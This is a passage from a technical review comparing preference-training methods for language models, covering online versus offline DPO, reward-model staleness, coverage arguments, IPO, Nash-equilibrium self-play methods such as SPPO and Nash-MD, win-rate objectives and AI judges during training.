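The clearest counterexample would be a task where judging a response is as complicated as writing one, but online training still performs much better. Finding one requires a measure of reward complexity that doesn't depend on which method performed better. Otherwise, researchers could explain away any result by revising their view of the task. Swamy and colleagues suggest estimating the complexity of reward models and policies from their internal workings, but they did not do this.

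The hypothesis also implies that the gap should vanish with unlimited comparisons, because enough data would determine the best policy directly. Instead, the gap held steady at 10–12 points. Swamy and colleagues reply that 93,000 comparisons may be far too few, and that the reward model may become more complicated as the data grow while remaining simpler than the policy. Both replies are reasonable, but they make the experiment a weak test. A gap that narrowed over a much larger range of data would be better evidence for the hypothesis.

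If the explanation is right, online training should also have a larger advantage on tasks that require more planning, such as long conversations or work by AI agents. Swamy and colleagues did not test this. Their comparisons of online and offline training used policies with at most 2.8 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4o judged all the win rates. The experiments show an advantage on this one family of tasks and make the explanation plausible there, but they cannot show how large the generation-verification gap is in coding, mathematics or open-ended conversation.

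If the hypothesis holds for a task, a developer with few human comparisons should use them to train a reward model instead of training the policy on them directly.

### Why implicit rewards generalise worse

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives a different reason for the weakness of implicit rewards, arguing that they rely more on the particular words in a response, while explicit reward models rely more on its meaning.

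The difference comes from how the two score a response. An explicit reward model computes the score from the network's internal vector for the whole response. Raising one response's score in training also tends to raise the scores of others with similar vectors, including paraphrases. A policy's implicit reward adds up the log-probabilities of specific tokens. Training makes those tokens more likely, but the score of a paraphrase that uses other tokens may rise less or even fall. Implicit rewards should therefore do especially badly when new responses express familiar ideas in different words.

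Razin, Lin and colleagues also dispute the idea that an implicit reward generalises badly because it has to learn to generate. They trained models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but can be very hard to find. After training, the models' implicit rewards distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones, although the models could not produce correct routes.

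This is a serious objection to one part of Swamy and colleagues' account, because it shows that a policy can judge accurately without becoming a good writer. It does not contradict their finding that online training produced better summaries. A reward model that depends less on wording would label new summaries more accurately, and the policy would benefit whether or not judging is simpler than writing. Testing both kinds of reward on a task whose answers are hard to generate but easy to check, with test responses worded much like the training data, could separate the two explanations. The explicit reward model should lose most of its advantage if wording is the main cause, and keep it if complexity is.

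## How much of the difference comes from fresh samples

DPO and two-stage RLHF differ in whether they use a separate reward model and whether they train the policy on fresh responses, but developers can make these two choices independently.

| | Stored responses | Fresh responses |
|---|---|---|
| Labels directly from people or a pairwise judge | Standard DPO | Online DPO with a pairwise judge |
| Labels or scores from a reward model | DPO on pairs ranked by a reward model | PPO, GRPO, or online DPO on pairs ranked by a reward model |

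Standard DPO and PPO are in opposite corners of the table. Comparing two methods in the same row isolates the effect of fresh responses.

### The contests of 2024

Several groups compared DPO with PPO in 2024. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) found that PPO outperformed DPO in all their experiments on dialogue and programming. They had tuned PPO carefully, using large batches, normalised advantages and a reference policy that was slowly updated towards the trained one.

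*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on the same preference data, training a 13-billion-parameter model on each of five datasets separately and testing it on 11 benchmarks. PPO's average score was 0.7 points higher than DPO's. PPO did better in coding (by 2.9 points), safety (2.3) and reasoning (1.3), but worse in truthfulness (by 2.5). The choice of dataset mattered much more, since DPO's average ranged from 54.7 to 61.0 across the five. Increasing the reward model from 13 billion to 70 billion parameters raised PPO's average only from 62.2 to 62.8.

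Ivison and colleagues suggested that training on stored responses might hold DPO back. Two other papers from that year examined the effect of fresh responses more closely. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), from Google DeepMind, found a clear advantage for online training. Its offline policies were better than its online policies at telling which of two responses was better, but worse at writing responses.

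*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) groups methods that sample from the current policy with methods that push down the probability of bad responses. Both help a policy concentrate on some good responses instead of spreading its probability over all of them. DPO already pushes down rejected responses, so on this account, of the two, it lacks only fresh samples.

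### Changing only how fresh the responses are

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied how fresh the training samples were. They started every run from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used a second copy of the model to write the training responses. In offline DPO, this copy kept its original weights. In online DPO, it received the trained model's weights after every training step, and in semi-online DPO after every 5, 10 or 100 steps. They also ran GRPO online.

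The instruction-following experiments used 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. A reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored several responses to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses formed a DPO pair. For mathematics, a program checked the final answers, and each pair contained one correct and one incorrect response. The AlpacaEval figures below are win rates adjusted for response length.

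| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4-1106 as judge | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o as judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o as judge | Math500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 | 47.4 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.2 | 53.7 |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 81.6 | 61.1 | 43.0 | 57.2 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 | 58.7 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 54.3 | 58.1 |

Online and offline DPO both built their pairs from the same reward model's scores, so online DPO's 30-point lead in the first column did not come from dropping the reward model. GRPO used those scores too, and its results were much closer to online DPO's than to offline DPO's. With fresh responses, the choice between a DPO loss and reinforcement learning made less difference, and neither was better on every benchmark.

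On most measures, responses from a copy updated every 10 steps worked almost as well as responses from one updated every step. In mathematics, even updating every 100 steps was enough, but training on the WildChat prompts was unstable at that interval. Less frequent updates save time because many machines can write the responses for the coming steps in parallel.

The size of the gain on chat benchmarks is less certain than its direction, because Athene-RM-8B tends to give longer answers higher scores and responses grew longer during online and semi-online training. Lanchantin and colleagues tried to compensate by choosing the checkpoint with the best length-adjusted reward. Fresh responses gave a gain of about 5 points in mathematics, where the results do not depend on a reward model. Online DPO on the WildChat prompts alone reduced accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%, but training on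 both kinds of prompt avoided this loss.

Some of the advantage of online training may also come from updating the reference policy. In some runs, Lanchantin and colleagues updated it along with the copy that wrote the responses. The KL penalty then measures the distance from a recent model instead of the original one, which lets the policy move further.

In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts, keeping DPO's reference policy fixed. One reward model judged two responses to each prompt. The offline runs made several passes over stored responses, while the online runs generated new responses before each pass. Besides DPO, they tested two methods that use the reward model's scores, not just which response won. Preference distillation trains on the win probability implied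 by the two scores, and REBEL trains the implicit-reward gap to equal the score gap.

| Method | AlpacaEval win rate, stored responses | AlpacaEval win rate, fresh responses |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, three passes | 41.3% | 45.4% |
| Preference distillation, three passes | 36.5% | 44.0% |
| REBEL, five passes | 33.9% | 42.9% |

The untrained model won 32.0%, so with a reward model, REBEL gained only about 2 points from stored responses and about 11 from fresh ones. For DPO, fresh responses added 4 points, far fewer than in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiment. Kim and colleagues' online DPO run refreshed its responses only twice after the first pass, while Lanchantin and colleagues' run refreshed them hundreds of times. The prompts and reward models also differed, so the two results do not establish how the gain depends on the number of refreshes.

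REBEL's result also shows the risk of updating the reference policy. Each round uses the previous round's policy as its reference, so in theory five rounds apply the reward five times, which is equivalent to dividing β by five. REBEL's win rate peaked at 43.8% in the third round and then declined. A variant that subtracts the reward already learned in earlier rounds was still improving in the fifth round.

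A similar difference appears in image generation, where online DPO beat offline DPO by 3 to 19 points on all five measures in *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026). The preferred images in the stored dataset were generally of higher quality than those the model generated during training, so better training examples cannot explain the online method's lead.

Developers of AI agents may still choose offline training, because each attempt at a long task is expensive. *OffSeeker* (2026), which trains a research agent, had a demonstration-trained model attempt each task several times and paired its two best attempts with its two worst, producing about 21,000 pairs for offline DPO. The pairs came from the model that DPO started with, but they became less representative of the policy's outputs as training went on.

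### What a fixed dataset leaves out

Researchers often explain the advantage of fresh responses in terms of coverage, which is how well the responses in the data represent those that the trained policy will produce. They measure coverage as a ratio of probabilities. If the trained policy gives a response 50% of the time, but the model that wrote the dataset gave it only 0.1% of the time, the ratio is 500. A mistake about that response has almost no effect on the training loss, but it affects half of the policy's responses.

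Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Importance of Online Data* that the guarantee for offline DPO requires global coverage, meaning that the ratio of a policy's response probabilities to the reference policy's stays below some limit for every policy that training could produce. The guarantee for RLHF requires only local coverage, where the limit applies to policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy.

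Suppose the reference policy gives responses A and B half the time each and never gives C, so the data contain only comparisons of A with B. Suppose also that DPO learns the correct gap between the implicit rewards of A and B but sets both rewards 0.01 too low. With β = 0.1, this makes A and B each about 10% less likely than they should be, and the missing probability goes to C. The DPO loss is still at its minimum, because it depends only on the gap between the two rewards. But the KL divergence from the reference policy is infinite, because that policy never gives C. A real language model gives every response some probability, so the divergence would be finite, but it could still be very large.

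In RLHF, the reward model may be just as wrong about C. But the policy trains on its own responses, so if it starts to produce C, the KL penalty applies immediately. Song and colleagues prove that if all scores lie between −R and R, the KL divergence of the best policy is at most 2R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 20, which is loose enough to allow a policy to always give a response that the reference policy gives about once in 500 million attempts.

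By this argument, fresh responses could help even if nobody labels them. Song and colleagues tested this with HyPO, which trains on stored pairs with the DPO loss but also samples new responses to calculate the KL penalty. On Reddit summaries, HyPO had a win rate of 46.4% and DPO 42.2% with a 1.4-billion-parameter model. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the rates were 50.5% and 44.4%. HyPO's KL divergence was also lower than DPO's, by 40% for the smaller model and 29% for the larger. HyPO still did worse than published results for PPO, which also scores its fresh responses.

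Despite the coverage argument, stored comparisons can contain information about other responses, because a network generalises. Suppose that C continues a trend from A to B, such as becoming more concise, and that the true rewards are 0 for A, 0.5 for B and 1 for C. If the network represents this trend, comparisons of A with B are enough for it to rank C highest. With β = 0.25 and a reference policy that gives each response a third of the time, the best policy gives C 87% of the time. A and B, the only responses in the data, both become less likely. But if people actually dislike very concise answers, the same data would produce the same policy, and only a fresh comparison involving C would reveal the mistake.

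The Google DeepMind researchers tested coverage and data quality and concluded that neither could convincingly explain the gap alone. Shi and colleagues' seesaw example also showed that fresh comparisons cannot overcome every limit of the policy.

### How fresh responses lead to better ones

Coverage changes during online training, though Song and colleagues treat it as fixed. The first batch of comparisons improves the policy a little, so the next batch contains more of the responses that the best policy would give. Those comparisons are more informative, and the policy improves again.

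Kim and colleagues calculate how much this can save. Let C be the worst coverage ratio near the start, R a limit on how far the policy's parameters can move, and ε the acceptable error in those parameters. Ignoring constants and some logarithmic factors, the number of comparisons needed is:

offline, in the worst case: C / ε²

online: the larger of R² / ε² and C × log(R/ε)

With C = 1,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, these come to 100,000 and about 3,900. Poor coverage increases the number of comparisons needed throughout offline training, but mainly in the early rounds of online training. Even the first online batch needs roughly C comparisons. If the starting model almost never writes a good response, sampling from it will not help until it produces one. The result also assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, a simple kind of policy that can express the right answer, and a judge whose labels follow the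 true preferences.

Most online methods rely on the model producing good responses by chance. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes online preference training as mainly reshaping what a model already does, because the model can learn only from responses it produces. Some researchers instead reward the policy for trying responses whose quality is uncertain.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* that the choice of opponent also matters. Suppose two new responses have rewards of 6 and 8, and the old policy's typical response has a reward of 0. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the new responses beat the old one 99.75% and 99.97% of the time, so it would take thousands of such comparisons to tell which is better. When the two new responses are compared with each other, the better one wins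 88% of the time. The number of comparisons needed in earlier theoretical guarantees therefore grew exponentially with the range of rewards.

SE-POPO compares the policy's responses with those of a fixed opponent and periodically replaces the opponent with the improved policy. It also adds a bonus for exploration. The number of comparisons it needs grows with the seventh power of the reward range. Ignoring constants, this is smaller than an exponential only when the range is above about 21.

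In practice, the bonus helped less than online training. Three rounds of ordinary online DPO raised a Llama 3 model's length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate from 10.2% to 36.1%, and SE-POPO, which adds the bonus, reached 40.1%. After three rounds, the win rate against the original model was 91.2% when Chen and colleagues drew both responses in each pair from the current policy, and 89.4% when they drew one of them from the original model.

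### When the reward model goes stale

Fresh responses need labels, and a reward model trained only on old responses may score new ones badly. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that this can happen even with unlimited comparisons. A reward model that cannot express the true reward will be wrong on some responses, and fitting it to the starting policy's responses puts the errors on those that policy rarely produces. As the policy changes, it starts to produce them more often, and the old fit is no longer the best one.

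A developer can collect new comparisons, but this is slow and expensive. Ackermann and colleagues instead refit the reward model to the old comparisons and give each pair a new weight:

weight = ( π_now(y_w|x) × π_now(y_l|x) ) / ( π_start(y_w|x) × π_start(y_l|x) )

A pair counts nine times as much if both responses are now three times as likely as they were at the start, and a quarter as much if both are half as likely. This weighting fits the reward model mainly to responses that the current policy would write.

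They tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, using a larger reward model to provide the labels and judge the results. The last column gives the win rate after training with three reward models in succession, the second and third reweighted.

| Starting model | Offline DPO | PPO or GRPO with one reward model | With reweighted reward models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 43.7% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
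| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 76.1% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 64.8% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion | 70.3% | 64.9% | 79.8% |

For the two largest models, offline DPO beat online training with a single reward model. Each result comes from one run, but they are evidence that fresh responses don't always help. The policy can learn the wrong behavior from fresh responses if they are poorly labeled.

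The reweighting probably explains only a small part of the improvement in the last column. Probabilities of whole responses can change by enormous factors, so a few pairs could dominate the fit. To prevent this, Ackermann and colleagues raise the weights to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into about 1.01. They also move the reference policy each time they refit the reward model. In a single-run test on the smallest model, PPO won 59.6% of comparisons. Moving the reference policy without refitting the reward model raised the win rate to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two reward models and 71.7% with three. Using a smaller β throughout did not match the full method.

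Ackermann and colleagues found that offline methods did better than online ones when there were few labelled pairs, and worse when there were many. This conflicts with Swamy and colleagues' finding that online training kept its lead as the number of comparisons fell. The results may differ because the two experiments required different numbers of comparisons to train a reward model accurate enough to guide a policy.

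Fresh samples can also lose their advantage when there are few labels, even if the true source labels every fresh response. In a protein-structure task in *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026), online and offline DPO performed about equally with 100 labels. With 1,000 labels, online DPO scored 0.71 on a measure of structural similarity, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 however many labels it had.

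## Optimising the win rate instead of a score

A developer can avoid scores by training the policy to maximise its win rate against an opponent. Win rates are defined even when preferences are cyclic, but they depend on the opponent, so the developer has to choose one.

### A fixed opponent

The simplest opponent is one that never changes, such as the model that wrote the responses in the dataset. IPO, which Azar and colleagues proposed as a remedy for DPO's unlimited reward gaps, maximises

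win rate against the opponent − β × KL(policy, reference policy)

This is the objective of two-stage RLHF with the win rate in place of the score, so the best policy has the same form:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × e^(w(y)/β)

Here w(y) is the probability that y beats a response drawn from the opponent. Unlike a score, which has no bounds, w(y) lies between 0 and 1, so with β = 0.1 the best policy changes the ratio of two responses' probabilities by a factor of at most e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

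IPO reaches this policy without estimating w(y), by minimising a loss on stored pairs:

loss = ( log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) − 1/(2β) )²

With β = 0.1, the loss on a single label is zero when the two log-ratios differ by 5. A wider gap raises the loss, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling. If judges disagree about a pair, a smaller gap minimises the average loss. When 60% of them prefer the same response, that gap is 1. Azar and colleagues prove that minimising the loss over all pairs gives the best policy for the objective, provided both responses in each pair are drawn independently from the opponent.

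Chen, Malladi and colleagues point out that the fixed target can leave the rejected response more likely than the preferred one. A gap of 5 multiplies the preferred response's probability relative to the rejected one by about 150. If the reference policy favoured the rejected response by 1,000 to 1, that response is still about seven times as likely as the preferred one after perfect training.

IPO drops the Bradley-Terry assumption but can still favour the same response. In the earlier A/B/C example, judges prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time and B to C 95% of the time, and B has the highest Bradley-Terry score. B also has the highest win rate against an opponent that chooses each response a third of the time. Counting a response as winning half the time against itself, B wins 62% of the time, A 57% and C 32%. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that also chooses the three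 equally often, IPO's optimal policy chooses B 60% of the time and A 37%.

Azar and colleagues report an experiment in which IPO and DPO chose different winners. IPO chose a response that beat each of three others 75% of the time. DPO chose one that beat one rival 99% of the time but lost to the other two 75% of the time. Azar and colleagues attribute DPO's choice to the extreme 99% preference. But with equal numbers of comparisons, the exact minimum of DPO's loss ranks responses by total wins, which would also put IPO's choice first. The difference therefore probably came from the sampling or the training, not from the objectives.

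### The policy as its own opponent

B owes its lead to its easy wins over C. Those wins matter less once the policy has almost stopped producing C, but a fixed opponent keeps producing it. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, instead look for the policy that does best against its strongest possible opponent:

maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′)

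Optimising the win rate defines a game in which two players each choose a policy, and each player's payoff is the probability that a judge prefers that player's response. The two payoffs add to 1 and the players have the same options, so the highest payoff either can guarantee is 50%. A policy that guarantees this is a Nash equilibrium of the game, which means no other policy beats it more than half the time. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 ensures that such a policy exists, as long as players can randomise their responses.

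In the A/B/C example, the equilibrium is to give A every time. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so any policy that sometimes gives B or C loses to A more than half the time.

Unlike the Bradley-Terry winner, this answer doesn't depend on how often each pair was compared. Munos and colleagues point out that a model that takes both responses as input can learn the true probability for each pair separately, so with unlimited data its predictions don't depend on which pairs are common. With limited data, it may still be inaccurate on pairs that judges rarely compared.

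### How training turns from B to A

Most algorithms for this game are based on one update, which makes responses more likely if they do well against the current policy:

new probability ∝ π(y|x) × e^(η × w(y))

Now w(y) is the win rate against the current policy, and η is the step size. Starting from equal shares with η = 1, the A/B/C example develops as follows:

| Updates | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | A's win rate | B's win rate |
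|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 57% | 62% |
| 3 | 40% | 43% | 18% | 56% | 54% |
| 6 | 46% | 45% | 9% | 55% | 49% |
| 10 | 56% | 41% | 3% | 54% | 46% |
| 50 | 99% | 1% | 0% | 50% | 40% |

B gains at first, but C loses to both A and B and becomes rare. Once C's share is below 22%, A has a higher win rate than B. This is also true if B starts far ahead. When B holds 85%, A 10% and C 5%, A wins 59% of the time against the mix and B wins 51%, so training favours A.

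If preferences form a cycle, this update may never converge. When the policy mostly produces A, whatever beats A becomes more valuable, and once the policy shifts to that response, whatever beats it becomes more valuable. The algorithms below deal with this in different ways.

### Self-play with the win rate as reward

Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, present a method called Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO). In each round:

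1. The policy produces several responses to the same prompt.
2. A judge compares them in pairs.
3. Each response receives a reward equal to the share of its comparisons that it won.
4. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, such as PPO, updates the policy on these rewards.

Earlier methods trained two policies against each other, which takes more memory and can be unstable. Swamy, Dann and colleagues prove that one policy is enough, because two identical players in a symmetric game face the same problem, make the same update and so remain identical.

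Their convergence proof uses regret, which is how much better the best single policy in hindsight would have done than the sequence of policies produced by training. If the average regret falls to zero, the average of those policies approaches the equilibrium at the same rate. For the update above, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T rounds, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many rounds. The rate improves to roughly 1/T if one policy beats all others by a clear margin and none of the others beats another by more than that margin. The A/B/C example fails this condition because B beats C by more than A beats either.

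An average policy is inconvenient for a language model because a developer would have to store the policy from every round and pick one at random for each response. Swamy, Dann and colleagues instead kept the single policy that did best on validation data, a choice the theorem does not cover.

The experiments tested SPO on small choice problems and simulated robots, not on text. With three options and circular preferences, SPO found the equilibrium mixture almost exactly. Training on a reward model usually ended with a single option, even though the model was refitted throughout on fresh comparisons. When a true reward determined the preferences, SPO generally did as well as the reward model or better. When some labels were flipped at random, SPO did noticeably worse on some tasks. A reward model averages out some of these errors, while SPO uses the labels as given.

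### SPPO

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, adapted the same update to language models. Their method has the same full name as SPO, so they shorten it to SPPO. In each round, the policy writes several responses to each prompt, and a preference model estimates each response's win rate against the others. SPPO then replaces the reinforcement learning step with a squared loss on single responses:

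loss = ( log( π(y|x) / π_t(y|x) ) − η × (w(y) − 1/2) )²

Here π_t is the policy from the start of the round. With η = 10, a response that wins 70% of the time should become about seven times as likely, one that wins 30% should become about one-seventh as likely, and the probability of one that wins half the time should not change. The trained policy then becomes π_t for the next round.

SPPO gives each response its own target, which directly discourages the likelihood displacement that DPO and IPO allow.

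The 1/2 in the loss is an approximation. The exact update requires a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1, and 1/2 gives the right constant only if every response wins half of its comparisons. With win rates in place of scores, *REBEL* (2024) avoids this constant by fitting only the differences in win rate between responses, but it then has no separate target for each response. *S-SPPO* (2026) treats the sizes of SPPO's preference margins as uncalibrated and adjusts them according to how similar the winning and losing responses are in meaning.

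Wu and colleagues prove the same 1/√T rate for their average policy as for SPO's. They assume that the network can express each round's update exactly, and they use the exact constant instead of 1/2.

### Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, guarantees that the last policy converges, so there is no need to store the earlier ones. It solves a version of the game in which both players pay a KL penalty:

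payoff = P(π beats π′) − β × KL(π, π_ref) + β × KL(π′, π_ref)

This game has exactly one equilibrium. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies it as a quantal response equilibrium, an older concept from economics. In the A/B/C example with β = 0.1 and an even reference policy, this equilibrium gives A 64% of the time and B 31%. IPO, with the same penalty and reference policy but a fixed opponent, gave A 37% and B 60%.

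Each Nash-MD update has two steps. The first builds an opponent between the current policy and the reference policy:

opponent(y|x) ∝ π(y|x)^(1−ηβ) × π_ref(y|x)^(ηβ)

The second step produces the next policy by multiplying the opponent's probability for each response y by e^(η × w(y)), where w(y) is the response's win rate against that opponent, and rescaling the results to sum to 1. If the step size η shrinks at a suitable rate, the policy's KL divergence from the equilibrium after T updates is at most 8 / (β²(T + 1)). For β = 0.1, this guarantees a divergence below 0.1 after about 8,000 updates. The theorem assumes exact win rates and a policy that can adjust each response's probability independently.

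For language models, Munos and colleagues use an approximate version that compares one response from the policy with one from a mixture of the policy and the reference policy. They tested different mixtures on a summarisation task, with Google's PaLM 2 model as the judge. The policies did best when the reference policy had a weight between 0.125 and 0.375. The policy trained with a weight of 0.125 beat one trained by pure self-play 59% of the time, and one trained only against the fixed starting model 84% of the time. The fixed opponent was probably too weak for the policy to learn much from it late in training. The online version of IPO can also avoid this problem because, as Munos and colleagues note, it is approximately self-play.

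### Should win rate be the measure of success?

Zhang and Ranganath (2025) argue in *Preference learning made easy* that win rate is the only measure of a policy that follows from preference data alone. They require a measure to weight prompts and responses by how often they occur. When the policy and its opponent each always give one response, the measure must also rise with the probability that judges prefer the policy's response. They prove that the only measures meeting both conditions are forms of win rate, which average h(P(y beats y′)), where y is the policy's response, y′ is the opponent's, and h is any increasing function. RLHF with Bradley-Terry preferences is the case in which h converts probabilities into log-odds.

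DPO's loss is not a measure of this kind, so the win rate can fall while the loss is falling, even with fresh responses. In the A/B/C example, imitating only the preferred responses would give a policy that starts with equal shares of A, B and C a win rate of only 53% against its original version, whereas always giving B would win 62%.

The proof doesn't determine h or the opponent, and both choices are important. For example, B is the best response to an opponent that gives each response equally often, but A is the best response to one that mostly gives B. Win rate is therefore a family of measures, and a developer still has to decide which opponents matter.

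Methods that optimise win rate did worse than this theory suggests. Zhang and Ranganath trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with PPO in 36 settings on each of two datasets, varying h, the KL penalty and the source of the preference probabilities. Win rates over the starting model ranged from 34% to 70%, and no choice was consistently best. Even taking the preference probabilities from the judge model that measured the final win rates did not consistently help.

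The training loss predicted the results better than any of these choices. Zhang and Ranganath conclude that how well they optimised the objective mattered more than which version they used, and they recommend running several random seeds. This evidence is rough because losses from different objectives are not on the same scale. The runs also did not test self-play, because the opponent was always the starting model.

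### Long decision problems

Complete attempts are harder to compare when a task has thousands of steps. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) instead compares individual moments, each made up of a situation and the action taken in it. One policy beats another if judges tend to prefer moments drawn from its long-run behaviour over moments drawn from the other's.

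They prove that a policy that considers only the current situation can do as well as one that remembers everything before it, if every fixed policy eventually settles into one long-run pattern, wherever it starts. The game is also much easier to solve than it looks. With 20 situations and two actions, there are about a million policies that always take the same action in the same situation. A standard solution would have to consider all of them, but theirs needs only 61 variables.

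For larger problems, they propose Hedged Policy Iteration, which updates the action probabilities in each situation according to the long-run preferences that follow from each action. The gap between its average policy and the equilibrium shrinks in proportion to 1/√K after K rounds. They report that it learned more efficiently than SPO across 13 simulated robot tasks, most of them 2,048 steps long. In their summary, they count 12 tasks on which its confidence interval was above SPO's or overlapped it, which is weaker evidence than 12 clear wins. Only two of the tasks had circular preferences, and none involved language.

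### When scores and win rates agree

If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the response with the highest score beats every other response, so it is the equilibrium and has the highest win rate against any opponent. Win-rate training and reward maximisation therefore have the same best policy when there is no KL penalty and the policy can give any response.

Maximising the win rate and maximising the average score can favour different policies when the policy can't always choose the best response, even if the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. Suppose one policy's responses always score 2, while another's score 8 40% of the time and 0 otherwise. The second policy has the higher average score, 3.2 compared with 2, but judges prefer the first policy's response 53% of the time. The size of the lead when the second policy scores 8 raises its average score, but each of those responses can add at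 most one win.

### What a mixture means for users

When preferences form a cycle, the equilibrium is a mixture of responses. In the Condorcet paradox, three equal groups rank the responses A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. The equilibrium gives each response a third of the time, so every user gets their first, second and last choices equally often. Always giving A would produce the same average satisfaction, but the second group would always get its last choice. The mixture spreads the bad results across the groups, but it doesn't match responses to the people who like them, which would require information about who is asking.

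The shares in a mixture can also be surprising. If A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and C beats A 60% of the time, the equilibrium mixture is two thirds C and one sixth each of A and B. C, which beats A, has to be common to offset A's large advantage over B.

Munos and colleagues argue that a mixture represents a diverse population better than a single winner. In their example, three groups of nearly equal size have cyclic preferences, and a tiny change in the groups' sizes changes which response scores highest but barely changes the equilibrium. With a KL penalty, however, RLHF's policy also changes less abruptly. If the groups make up 31.3%, 34.3% and 34.3% of users, the Bradley-Terry scores differ by at most about 0.04. With β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, RLHF gives the three responses about 40%, 33% and 27% of the time.

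The equilibrium policy can always give the same response even when users disagree. If 51% of users prefer A and 49% prefer B, the equilibrium without a KL penalty is to give A every time. With an exact 50–50 split, every policy is an equilibrium, including one that always gives A. Swamy, Dann and colleagues use such a split to show how a reward model can leave half of a population unsatisfied, but the equilibrium condition alone also allows that result.

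### Why the majority winner may not do the most good

A win counts the same whether the preference is strong or weak. Suppose 60% of users value A at 0.6 and B at 0.5, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. If everyone votes for the response they value more, A wins 60% of the time and is the equilibrium, but its average value is 0.36 and B's is 0.70. A reward model fitted to the same votes would also rank A first, because the votes contain no information about strength. Gölz and colleagues proved that training for the equilibrium still has the better worst-case guarantee of the two.

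A similar problem arises when the results of an action are uncertain. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026), a draft on training agents only from comparisons, describes a choice between a safe action that is always worth 0 and a risky one that is worth 1 with probability 0.9 and −20 otherwise. The risky action wins 90% of the comparisons, so training on win rate favours it, although its average value is −1.1. Even with exact rewards, GRPO chose the risky action in all 20 of Yu's runs, and only training without GRPO's division by the standard deviation chose the safe one.

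## Asking an AI judge for comparisons during training

A developer who trains on an AI judge's preferences can either collect the judge's verdicts in advance and train a reward model on them, or query the judge about the policy's new responses at every training step.

### Distilling the judge or querying it

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee and colleagues at Google (2023) had a language model compare pairs of responses and fitted a reward model to its choices. In a second version, they dropped the reward model and had the language model rate each new response from 1 to 10 while the policy trained. The direct ratings worked better than the reward model.

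*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo et al., 2024) used a language model to compare responses during online DPO training. The researchers could change what the policy learned by rewriting the judge's instructions, for example to ask for shorter answers. A developer who had distilled the judge's preferences into a reward model would have to relabel the data and refit the model to make the same change.

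The distilled model takes much less compute to run, but it can become less accurate as the policy moves away from the responses it learned from. It also has to express the judge's preferences as scores. Yu tested how much this matters on simulated control tasks, where a program with access to the true reward supplied the comparisons. The direct method compared eight attempts and reinforced actions that led to more wins. A variant also subtracted the result that a learned model predicted from the situation alone, so that actions weren't credited for a favorable situation. The alternative fitted a reward model to the same comparisons and trained on it with PPO. Higher returns are better.

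| Task | Direct comparisons | Direct, with expected result subtracted | Reward model | Comparisons the reward model explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,481 | 2,196 | 2,371 | 99% |
| Hopper | 1,881 | 2,114 | 1,827 | 100% |
| LunarLander | 262 | 258 | 205 | 70% |
| Acrobot | −128 | −86 | −208 | 80% |

The two approaches were comparable overall in Yu's planned tests. The reward model was significantly worse on LunarLander, where it explained the fewest comparisons. A developer can measure how many comparisons a reward model explains before deciding whether to train on it.

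Querying a judge directly is also risky because the policy may produce pairs on which nobody has tested the judge. Yu added a requirement to LunarLander that the craft finish on the left half of the pad, and had a small Gemini model judge the attempts from written descriptions. Before training, when shown one left landing and one right landing, the judge picked the left one 98% of the time. But early in training almost every attempt is a crash, and the descriptions left out the craft's speed, so the judge could not tell a near-landing from a high-speed impact. In all five runs, the craft crashed in every episode.

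With speed and leg contact added to the descriptions, 99% of the attempts that avoided a crash ended on the left. But only 27% of all attempts landed, compared with 92% when a program that knew the full goal made the comparisons. The judge still guessed when two crashes were about equally bad.

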